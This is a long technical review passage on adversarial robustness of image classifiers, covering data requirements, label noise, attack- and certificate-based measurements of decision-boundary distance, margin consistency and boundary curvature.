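With fewer examples than the lower bound, every learning method has an expected robust error of about one half, no better than giving every input the same label. At a fixed budget, robust accuracy therefore requires at least about $\sqrt d/\log d$ times as many examples as standard accuracy. For $d=3{,}072$, $\sqrt d/\log d$ is about 7 and $\sqrt d$ is about 55, but the constants are unknown, so these numbers are not predictions for CIFAR-10.

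The upper bound comes from a simple linear classifier, which also makes it easy to see what goes wrong. It reverses the sign of the examples from the second class and averages all the examples to get its weights:

$$w=\theta+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g$$

where $g$ is random noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. A new input from the first class gets an average score of about $d$, because the noise in $w$ is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. But an ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, and absolute values don't cancel out. When noise dominates the weights, this reduction is about $0.8\,\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. It stays below $d$ only if $n$ exceeds about $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

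Here is an example with $d=10{,}000$, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25:

| Training examples | Tilt from the best boundary | Average score | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Fall under attack | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79° | 10,000 | 2,550 | 10,200 | 0.004% | about 50% |
| 10 | 58° | 10,000 | 940 | 3,800 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Unlimited | 0° | 10,000 | 500 | 2,500 | near 0 | near 0 |

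With one example, the boundary is almost at right angles to where it should be, yet the classifier labels nearly every unperturbed input correctly.

Both accounts of boundary error fit this case, depending on whether one compares classifiers or inputs to the same classifier. The average score is the same in each row, but the attack lowers it four times as much with one training example as with unlimited data, so the slope is too steep. Within any one linear classifier, the slope is the same at every input, and the inputs that flip differ from the rest only in having smaller margins. A researcher who compared inputs within the one-example classifier would therefore conclude that the boundary is too close and the output change is normal, even though noise from the small training set has made the slope too steep everywhere.

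How much extra data is needed depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues' second model uses inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of these values undoes any ℓ∞ attack with a budget below 1, so one training example is again enough. Adding a similar step to networks greatly reduced the data they needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

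Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why the Gaussian lower bound might not apply to photographs. Photographs may have less noise than the Gaussian model assumes. A network may also have useful built-in assumptions, such as convolution, whereas the bound is for a method that has to work for most values of θ. However, adversarially trained image networks have much lower robust accuracy on test images than on training images, which is at least consistent with a shortage of data.

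### Mislabelled points among correct ones

Wrong labels can also misplace the boundary. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove this for any classifier that fits its training labels perfectly. Suppose that most of the data fall inside small balls of radius ρ, each containing a single class and a reasonable share of the data, and that every training label has a small chance of being wrong. With enough training examples, every ball almost certainly contains at least one mislabelled example. The classifier gives the wrong answer at that point, and every other point in the ball is at most 2ρ away. An attacker with a budget of 2ρ can therefore make the classifier fail on any input in these balls.

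Many inputs can be vulnerable well before every ball contains a mislabelled example. Suppose the data fall evenly into 1,000 balls and 1% of labels are wrong. Sanyal and colleagues' condition for every ball to contain a mislabelled example with 99% probability requires about 1.15 million training examples. With 50,000, about 39% of the balls would contain one, so about the same share of inputs would be vulnerable. Standard test error could still be almost zero if the network were wrong only very close to the mislabelled points.

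They tested the idea on 4,000 training examples made by adding random noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1. They flipped some of the labels and trained a network without adversarial training. When the noise was weak, the examples of each digit were too similar for the network to fit the flipped labels, and adversarial error stayed low. When the noise was stronger, the network fitted all the flipped labels. For some proportions of flipped labels, test error stayed near zero while adversarial error rose sharply. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training points.

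Adversarial training avoids some of this. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, about 9,000 in total. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. It still fitted about 8,000 random labels, most of them wrong, since only about 900 of the 9,000 would have been right by chance.

Adversarial training makes label noise more harmful if it fits a wrong label throughout the ε-ball around a training image. The wrong prediction then extends ε from the mislabelled image, so it can overlap the ε-ball of a correctly labelled image up to 2ε away.

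Ignoring unusual examples can also cause errors. Sanyal and colleagues built a two-dimensional task with the data in circles of different sizes. Ordinary networks classified every circle correctly, but with very narrow margins around many of them. Adversarially trained networks kept the boundary well away from the large circles but misclassified some of the small ones, so adversarial training had replaced boundary error with natural error on those small circles.

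The label-noise theorem concerns where the boundary lies, but not how steeply the logits change across it. A network could fit a wrong label with a sudden change in its logits near that point, or with small margins throughout the neighbourhood. The theorem is also hard to apply to photographs. At a budget of 8/255, the balls would have a radius of only 4/255, so the argument works only where the dataset has many near-copies of the same image. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they do not claim that label noise is the only cause of adversarial examples.

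### The ideal classifier as the budget shrinks

Most of these problems would disappear with unlimited data and perfect training. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, study that ideal for two classes. They assume the exact distribution of the data is known and consider the classifier with the lowest robust error at budget ε among all possible classifiers. As ε shrinks to zero, that classifier's boundary approaches that of the Bayes classifier, which assigns each input to the class more likely to have produced it.

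Earlier proofs had shown that the volume on which the two classifiers disagree shrinks to zero, but this still allows a tiny island of wrong predictions deep inside a class, the kind of error an attacker looks for. Morris and Murray rule out such islands in any bounded part of the input space, once ε is small enough, by proving convergence in the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point of one region to the nearest point of the other. Removing an island where the other class is more likely reduces natural error in proportion to the island's volume, while the new boundary adds robust error in proportion to its surface area times ε. When ε is small enough, the reduction is larger than the increase.

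A one-dimensional example shows how the boundary moves. Suppose 80% of inputs come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and 20% from one centred on 4, both with standard deviation 1. The Bayes boundary is at 2.35. The boundary with the lowest robust error is at

$$t=2+\frac{\ln 4}{4-2\epsilon}$$

which gives 2.46 for ε = 0.5 and 2.36 for ε = 0.1. The larger budget pushes the boundary towards the rarer class. Even this ideal classifier has a boundary error of about 3 percentage points at ε = 0.5, because the classes overlap and any boundary between them has to pass close to some inputs.

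If an empty gap separates the classes, every boundary inside the gap is Bayes-optimal. Morris and Murray's result then guarantees only that the robust boundary ends up in the gap or arbitrarily close to it. Zero robust error at a fixed budget ε also requires the boundary to stay at least ε away from both classes.

The ideal classifier has no logits, so the steepness of its output does not affect the result. A real network has a limited set of possible boundaries, a finite training set and a loss that depends on probabilities, and each of these can keep it from matching the ideal classifier. The theorem also provides little information about the budgets that people use. Morris and Murray prove that the distance between the two boundaries shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. For a CIFAR-10 image at $\epsilon = 8/255$, that power of $\epsilon$ is about 0.999, barely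 below its value of 1 when the budget covers the whole pixel range. They expect the true distance to shrink in proportion to $\epsilon$ but have not proved it.

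## Measured distances from images to the boundary

Researchers can estimate the distance from each image to a trained network's decision boundary (the robust radius) even when the correct boundary is unknown. According to Ngnawé and colleagues, exact methods work only for networks with up to about 100,000 activations (the outputs of internal units). For larger networks, attacks give upper bounds on the robust radius and proofs give lower bounds.

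### Upper bounds from attacks

A successful PGD attack at 8/255 shows that the boundary is at most 8/255 from the image, but the true distance could be 7/255 or 1/255. A minimal-perturbation attack searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. Running it once per image gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced an early attack of this kind. It applies the linear formula for the radius over and over:

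1. At the current point $x_i$, divide the predicted class's lead over each rival by the slope of that lead. This gives a first-order distance to each rival's boundary.
2. Pick the rival $s$ with the shortest distance and step to where its boundary would be if the network were linear. In the ℓ2 norm, with $m_s$ for the lead over that rival, the step is

$$\delta_i=-\frac{m_s(x_i)}{\|\nabla m_s(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla m_s(x_i)$$

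3. Repeat from the new point until the prediction changes. The size of the total displacement is the distance estimate.

Each step of DeepFool moves toward the boundary nearest to the current point, which may not be the boundary nearest to the original image. DeepFool also stops at the first point it finds with a different prediction, even if another such point is closer to the original image.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, changed both of these things. Their attack, FAB, is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. At each step it finds the points on the estimated boundary nearest to the current point and to the original image, and moves to a weighted average of the two. After crossing the boundary, it goes a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there, so it can find smaller perturbations.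 A short final search along the line to the original image brings the best result closer to the boundary, and the attack can restart from random points.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, four of them adversarially trained, at five ℓ∞ budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 58.81% under DeepFool and 45.47% under FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst case, robust accuracy was 78.1 points higher under DeepFool than under the best attack, and 17.1 points higher under FAB, so both can overestimate distances. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD lowered robust accuracy by about one point more than FAB on average.

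Unlike FAB, PGD can give different results when the logits are rescaled. On one CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 90.2% at 8/255. The network's large logits had made the loss gradient that PGD follows vanish. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack gave 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB gave 0.3% on the original network.

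Estimating the distance without searching for the boundary can be much less accurate. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a small network to tell ships from planes and used general-purpose optimisation software to find the closest point where the two classes tie. Different algorithms nearly always agreed on the point. The first-order estimate, which divides the margin between the classes by its slope at the image, was too low by a factor of about 2 for the images nearest the boundary and sometimes 20 or more for distant ones, because the margin shrank more slowly on the way to the boundary than that slope suggested. Following the gradient's direction until the classes tied gave distances averaging 1.06 times the shortest found, although for 7% of images the search left the range of valid images first. This network had only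 standard training, so the errors may differ in size for adversarially trained networks.

### Lower bounds from certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the prediction. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, compute one for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones:

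1. For a given budget, bound the input to every ReLU, layer by layer.
2. If a unit's input could be either positive or negative, replace its bent input-output line with the smallest triangle that contains it. The relaxed network can then produce every output that the real one can, plus some that it can't.
3. Find a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over each rival among all the outputs of the relaxed network. The triangles make this a linear programme, and a single pass through a modified copy of the network gives a valid bound.
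4. If every lead stays positive, the prediction is safe throughout the ε-ball.

The largest budget at which an image passes this test is a lower bound on its robust radius. Finding that budget took five or six steps of Newton's method per image.

For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the certified distance of correctly classified images was around 0.007 in the ℓ∞ norm, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Wong and Kolter then trained a network to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss at a budget of 0.1, and the certified distance rose to about 0.1.

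The true distances may have risen by less than that, because certified distances are usually loose lower bounds for a network that wasn't trained to make them tight. For the ordinary network, PGD with a budget of 0.1 failed to cause an error on about 18% of test images, although that budget was 14 times the typical certified distance. The true distance for each of those images could be anywhere from its certified distance to more than 0.1.

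The network with certified training has much closer bounds. It misclassified 1.80% of unperturbed test images and 4.11% under PGD, and its certificate guarantees an error of at most 5.82% under any attack within the budget. The boundary error is therefore between 2.31 and 4.02 percentage points. On photographs of house numbers, the gap between PGD and the certificate was about 7 points, even at a budget of 0.01.

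Wong and Kolter's training method differs from PGD adversarial training, and in 2018 it required far too much computation for networks of ImageNet size. Measurements on large adversarially trained networks therefore rely mostly on attacks, and the distances below are all upper bounds on the true distance to the boundary.

### How the average distance changes during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to measure the average distance from images to the decision boundary after every epoch, or pass through the training data. Each measurement used 1,000 randomly chosen images. Their main example is a convolutional network trained for 40 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

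Under standard training, the average distance from images to the boundary jumped after the first epoch and then fell for the rest of training. It fell even while test error was still improving, so overfitting doesn't easily explain the drop. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary.

Mickisch and colleagues trained adversarially by replacing half of each batch with PGD images. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance to the boundary stayed fairly high, with only a slight decline late in training. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the average ℓ2 distance was nearly twice that of standard training, even though the PGD attack had used the ℓ∞ norm. Since the same architectures could keep the boundary farther away, a lack of capacity does not explain the decline under standard training.

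In both kinds of training, misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary kept approaching them. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the loss pulls the boundary towards misclassified images because it penalises wrong predictions. When the boundary passes one of these images, the prediction becomes correct, but the image is still very close to the boundary. If this also happens in adversarial training, some images move from natural error to boundary error, and part of the boundary error would consist of images that the network has only just learned to classify.

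Mickisch and colleagues' adversarial-training results cover only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and they rely on DeepFool to measure distance. Croce and Hein found that DeepFool was much weaker than FAB on an adversarially trained MNIST network, so some of the apparent gain in distance could come from DeepFool getting worse at finding the nearest boundary point. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking the distances with stronger attacks or formal verification.

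### An average distance below the training budget

Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, applied the same method to CIFAR-10. For their ResNet-18 with ℓ∞ adversarial training, the mean ℓ∞ distance from images to the boundary was 0.0139, or about 3.5/255. They report that this is below the budget used in training. They don't state that budget, but the usual one is 8/255.

This sounds like direct evidence that adversarial training leaves the boundary too close, but the other measurements in the comparison make it hard to trust:

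| Network | Training | Mean ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 0.0227 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial, ℓ2 | 0.0824 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial, ℓ∞ | 0.0139 |
| ResNet-50 | standard | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial, ℓ2 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial, ℓ∞ | 0.303 |

The ordinary ResNet-18 has a larger mean distance than the ResNet-18 with ℓ∞ adversarial training, yet its accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack was 7%, compared with 57% for the latter. The ResNet-50 with ℓ∞ training has a mean distance 22 times that of the ResNet-18 with the same training. The ResNet-50's mean is almost certainly too high, because PGD with a budget of 0.25 reduced that network's accuracy from 87% to 5%. Garaev and colleagues also noticed that the adversarially trained ResNet-18's small distance conflicts with its accuracy under attack, and they question whether DeepFool measures distance reliably.

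Even with perfect measurements, a mean distance does not determine robust accuracy. Suppose three networks label every image correctly and have a mean radius of 10/255:

- In one, every radius is 10/255, so robust accuracy at 8/255 is 100%.
- In another, half the radii are 2/255 and half are 18/255, so it is 50%.
- In the last, nine images in ten have a radius of 5/255 and the tenth has one of 55/255, so it is 10%.

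In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's network, one image was 0.178 from the boundary in the ℓ2 norm and another was 2.14 away, about 12 times as far.

A network can also be fairly robust when its mean radius is below ε. If 60% of images have a radius of 9/255 and the rest have one of 1/255, the mean is 5.8/255, but robust accuracy at 8/255 is 60%. However, the share of robust images can't exceed the mean divided by ε, because each one adds at least ε to the sum of the radii. A mean of 3.5/255 therefore allows at most 44% robust accuracy at 8/255. If Garaev and colleagues used that budget for their PGD test, the 57% must be too high, and PGD must have missed adversarial examples that DeepFool found.

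To explain boundary error, one needs to know which images have small radii and what else distinguishes them.

### Ranking images by logit margin

Ngnawé and colleagues measured the radius image by image and compared it with the logit margin. They call a network margin-consistent if the two quantities put any two images in the same order:

$$r(x_1)\le r(x_2)\ \Longleftrightarrow\ m(x_1)\le m(x_2)\qquad\text{for all }x_1,x_2$$

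Here $r$ is the robust radius and $m$ is the logit margin. Images A and C in the earlier example break this rule, because both have a margin of 3.0 but their radii are 12/255 and 6/255.

Their theorem is that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget ε and every finite set of images, some margin threshold λ separates the vulnerable images (radius at most ε) from the robust ones without error. The proof has two parts:

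- Suppose the network is margin-consistent. Take the vulnerable image with the largest radius and use its margin as λ. Since margins and radii have the same order, every vulnerable image has a margin of at most λ and every robust image has a larger one.
- Suppose it isn't. Then there are two images where the first has the larger radius but not the larger margin. Set ε to the second image's radius, so that only the second image is vulnerable. Any threshold high enough to include it also includes the first, so no threshold works.

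Real networks are only partly consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues measured how consistent they are with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the share of image pairs that the two quantities put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.75 means 87.5% of pairs are in the same order.

They ran FAB without a budget limit on all 10,000 test images for 19 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 13 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Most of the networks came from RobustBench. As a check, they compared robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated radius above 8/255. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This is reassuring, but the check is limited because it compares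 totals at one budget and AutoAttack includes a version of FAB.

They then tested how well a low logit margin identifies vulnerable images. In the table below, "pairs in the right order" is the chance that a random vulnerable image has a smaller margin than a random robust one (the AUROC, a standard detection score). "False alarms" is the share of robust images whose margins fall below the threshold that catches 95% of vulnerable ones.

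| Networks | Norm and budget | Rank correlation τ | Pairs in the right order (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93.0 to 97.9 | 13.3 to 32.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.28 | 67.5 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DyART | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.43 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94.4 to 98.0 | 12.4 to 30.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 95.6 to 99.0 | 5.5 to 21.9 |
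| ImageNet, 5 networks | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91.0 to 96.3 | 24.9 to 36.5 |

(The paper's text gives a highest correlation of 0.86, slightly above the 0.85 in its results table. The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 images.)

Ngnawé and colleagues found a strong correlation within every class of a strongly consistent CIFAR-10 network, so the correlation is not just a result of some classes being easier than others. It also doesn't depend on how robust the network is. One CIFAR-100 network had a τ of 0.83 and a robust accuracy of 18.95%, while the DyART network had a τ of 0.43 and a robust accuracy of 63.89%.

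The logit margin threshold that detects 95% of vulnerable images varies widely between networks. It was 11.04 for a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training and 1.20 for another CIFAR-10 network, so a margin of 5 would be low for the first and high for the second. This would be expected if the networks' logits are on different scales.

### The two exceptions

MMA and DyART are both designed to increase the distance to the boundary directly during training. This may be why their logit margins predict radius so poorly, since such a method can change the radius without a corresponding change in the margin. But two networks are weak evidence, and an ℓ2 network trained with MMA had a τ of 0.66, close to the values for the other networks.

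Unequal distances between the classes' final-layer weights explain little of the mismatch. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, τ rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 for the MMA network and from 0.43 to 0.45 for DyART. Most of the mismatch must therefore arise in the mapping from pixels to features.

They suggest that margin consistency holds when the earlier layers preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. A perturbation of a given size would then move every image about equally far in feature space. In support, they found that an image's radius correlates with the distance between its features and those of its nearest adversarial example, and that this feature distance correlates with the logit margin.

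For the two exceptions, MMA and DyART, Ngnawé and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate the radius from an image's features, using 5,000 training images with known FAB distances. The network's estimates had a correlation with the radius of 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for DyART, compared with 0.28 and 0.43 for the logit margin. The features therefore contain information about the distance to the boundary that the logit margin lacks.

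### Low margins and steep slopes

The radius depends on both margin and slope, so if slopes varied greatly and independently of margin, ranking images by margin would be a poor guide to their ranking by radius. In most of these networks the two rankings agree well, so vulnerable images are mostly low-margin images. Failures like image C's, with a high margin and a steep slope, must be a minority.

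This counts against the simplest version of the excessive-change account, in which vulnerable and robust images have similar margins and differ only in slope. It is much less informative about how slopes differ between the two groups. The following example has four images in each of three networks, with slopes in logits per 1/255 and radii in units of 1/255:

| Logit margin | Equal slopes: slope → radius | Gentler at low margins: slope → radius | Steeper at low margins: slope → radius |
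|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.35 → 3.4 | 0.16 → 7.5 | 0.60 → 2.0 |
| 2.7 | 0.35 → 7.7 | 0.34 → 7.9 | 0.40 → 6.8 |
| 3.0 | 0.35 → 8.6 | 0.36 → 8.3 | 0.30 → 10.0 |
| 4.0 | 0.35 → 11.4 | 0.45 → 8.9 | 0.25 → 16.0 |

All three networks are perfectly margin-consistent, and in each of them the top two images fail at 8/255. In the middle network, the failing images have the gentlest slopes, as Wang and Liu's explanation predicts. In the network on the right, they have the steepest, and the image with a margin of 2.7 would be safe if its slope were 0.30, like the next image's. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't show what share of failures comes from low margins rather than steep slopes.

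The detection scores may also overstate how well the margin explains boundary error. Ngnawé and colleagues measured distances for all test images, including misclassified ones, and counted an image as vulnerable if any change within the budget altered its predicted class. The ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training misclassified 18% of the test images before any attack. In Mickisch and colleagues' networks, misclassified images tended to be near the boundary. If the same is true here, and these images also tend to have low logit margins, including them makes the detection scores higher than they would be for correctly classified images alone.

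Ranking images by margin or radius does not explain why some margins are low. An image might have a low margin because the network never learned features that separate its class from the runner-up, or because adversarial training lowered the margin while flattening the output around the image. In both cases, the image would rank near the bottom by both measures.

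## The shape of the boundary near an image

Two images with the same robust radius can have very different surroundings. One may be near a small pocket of wrong predictions in a region that the network otherwise labels correctly, while the other may be near a broad boundary with a large region of another class behind it. An attack can easily miss a small pocket, so training might leave it in place. A broad boundary is much easier to find, so if one still lies within the budget after training, a weak attack is unlikely to be the reason.

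We can't distinguish these cases by adding random noise to the image. Suppose a flat boundary that extends endlessly is 0.3 from a CIFAR-10 image in the ℓ2 norm, and a random perturbation has length 0.5. That length is spread over 3,072 dimensions, so the perturbation typically moves the image only about 0.009 towards the boundary, or 3% of the distance needed. Random noise of this length would therefore almost never cross even a boundary this large.

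Adding noise to the adversarial example is more promising. Behind a flat boundary, at least half of the noisy copies keep the wrong class, however strong the noise, whereas in a small pocket, strong noise nearly always restores the original class. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) measures the strongest noise at which 70% of noisy copies keep their class. For large networks on MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial examples tolerated significantly less noise than natural images. But near a flat boundary, this measure is about 1.9 times the distance to the boundary, and most attacks stop just after crossing it. The low values therefore fit a flat boundary as well as a pocket.

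### Up to 50 directions from each image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for the boundary in many directions around each image instead of only the nearest one. Their search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best direction available at each stage:

1. Find the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction and keeps every pixel value in its valid range.
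2. Find the shortest one at right angles to the first.
3. Continue, with each new perturbation at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.

For the $m$-th direction, they approximately solve

$$\min_{\delta_m}\ \frac{1}{L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x+\delta_m)}+\kappa\,\|\delta_m\|_2\qquad\text{with}\quad\langle\delta_k,\delta_m\rangle=0\ \text{ for all } k<m$$

The first term shrinks as the cross-entropy loss $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ grows, so minimising it pushes the image towards a wrong prediction. The second term penalises long perturbations, and a binary search sets its weight κ.

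They applied this to 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. They used two architectures, a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet, each with and without adversarial training. The adversarial training used a perturbation budget of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

In every network, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as directions were added, with most of the growth in the first few. Some growth is inevitable because each new direction has to satisfy one more condition than the last, but the method doesn't force the growth to be slow. Adversarial training moved the boundary outwards, and the training method affected the distance far more than the architecture did.

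Paiton and colleagues give the ResNet-50 results as accuracies at various distances. Dividing these by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the number of images, out of 100, with a boundary within each distance:

| ResNet-50 training | ℓ2 distance | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
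| Adversarial | 0.25 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2.0 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

Without adversarial training, every image has a decision boundary within a distance of 0.5 in at least ten perpendicular directions. With adversarial training, 28 images have a boundary that close in the first direction, but only seven do in the second and four in the tenth.

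Pockets could explain the drop from 28 to seven, but a flat boundary would also produce it. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so every later direction in the search runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it. A second direction can succeed only if the boundary bends or another class's boundary is nearby. However, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could cross a flat boundary 0.25 away in any direction up to 60 degrees from the perpendicular. Four mutually perpendicular directions fit within that limit, but the greedy search would find only one because it takes the perpendicular first.

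The space between the directions is more informative, because if each direction led to a separate pocket, most paths between them would miss the pockets and meet the boundary much farther out. Paiton and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of the directions they had found for each image, and distances again grew smoothly as the number of directions rose to 50. The ratio of the largest distance along these combinations to the largest along the original directions was consistently smaller after adversarial training. They conclude that the boundary stays close throughout a large, continuous region, which contradicts the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated.

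This conclusion is less certain for the adversarially trained network within its budget. Few images have more than one direction in which the boundary lies within 0.5, so most of the region they sampled is farther out. They also left out paths on which a pixel value would leave its valid range before the path reached the boundary. This removed up to 40% of paths for the adversarially trained network and up to 60% for the ordinary one. The boundary is probably far away on many of the omitted paths.

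At larger distances, a changed prediction isn't always a mistake. A perturbation of length 1.12 in the eleventh direction from one image of a ship made the adversarially trained network classify the image as a car, and Paiton and colleagues say that a person might make the same mistake at first glance. An image of a horse, however, still clearly looked like a horse after a perturbation of length 1.2.

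The boundary near an image often separates it from several other classes. Adversarial training made the mix of neighbouring classes more even for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with the ResNet-50 (all except birds and ships), but for only six with the WideResNet. This may explain some of the later directions, since a path parallel to the dog boundary can still cross the deer boundary.

All these distances are upper bounds in the ℓ2 norm, and 100 images are a small sample. Paiton and colleagues don't compare the 28 images on which the model fails within the budget with the 72 on which it doesn't. The boundary could have a different shape around those 28 images, and the averages wouldn't show it.

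### Adversarial training flattens the boundary

Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature at points near 50 of the images. They used ResNet-50s with a smooth activation function because the boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, which have zero curvature, joined at sharp edges. At every point, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training flattened the boundary overall, more so near images than farther away.

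Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, had already found a similar effect on the loss. After they trained an ordinary ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool, the loss curved much less at 100 random test images. A single gradient step also became almost as effective an attack as 20 steps of PGD. At 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under the single step and 0.2% under PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

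They also derived how curvature affects the distance to the boundary, assuming that the loss near an image is a quadratic function. Let $c$ be the increase in loss needed to change the prediction, $g$ the gradient of the loss at the image and $\nu$ the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The ℓ2 distance $r$ then satisfies

$$r\ \ge\ \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

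As $\nu$ approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches $c/\|g\|$, the first-order estimate of the distance, with the loss in place of the logit margin. With $c$ and $\|g\|$ both equal to 1, the bound falls from 1 at zero curvature to 0.5 at $\nu=4$ and 0.33 at $\nu=12$, because the loss rises increasingly fast on the way to the boundary. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after.

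Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether flatness causes robustness by penalising curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, penalises how much the gradient of the loss changes over a short step in the direction of the gradient's sign. The table gives CIFAR-10 results under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The adversarial training figures come from the 2018 paper that introduced PGD training.

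| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| ResNet, adversarial | 79.4 | 43.7 | 35.7 |
| Wide ResNet, CURE | 83.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Ordinary training gives 0.0% robust accuracy, so reducing curvature alone provides most of the robustness that adversarial training does. Gradient masking seems unlikely, because 100 PGD steps lowered the wide network's robust accuracy under CURE only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was weaker than PGD. But more than 40 points of boundary error remain, even though the loss is about as flat as after adversarial fine-tuning. Flattening the loss brings the distance to the boundary close to its first-order estimate, but that estimate can still be smaller than the perturbation budget.

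The loss and the decision boundary can have different curvature. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, but its cross-entropy loss is curved. Rescaling the logits changes the curvature of the loss without moving the boundary, so some of the measured flattening of the loss could come from a change in logit scale.

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for the curvature of the boundary itself were wrong too. They tested two of them on spheres, where the curvature is one divided by the radius. A formula from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli was sometimes wrong by a factor of more than 100,000. The other formula, from Poole and colleagues, did much better than the comparison suggests. Its reported errors are exactly what a single extra value of zero, for the direction perpendicular to the surface, would cause if all its other values were correct. These problems don't affect the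 conclusion that adversarial training flattens the boundary, because Paiton and colleagues also found this flattening with their own formula.

Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, report that flatness also makes the boundary easier to find. They ran DeepFool on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The average ℓ2 distance to the boundary was 0.209 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 3.618 for an adversarially trained one, but the median number of steps DeepFool needed fell from four to two. For one photograph, they also measured the gap between the two largest logits along the path to the boundary, and it shrank more steadily in the adversarially trained network. An attack would have much more trouble finding adversarial examples if they lay in scattered pockets.

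### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explains why a broad boundary might lie so close to so many images. Like the codimension argument, the model assumes that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space.

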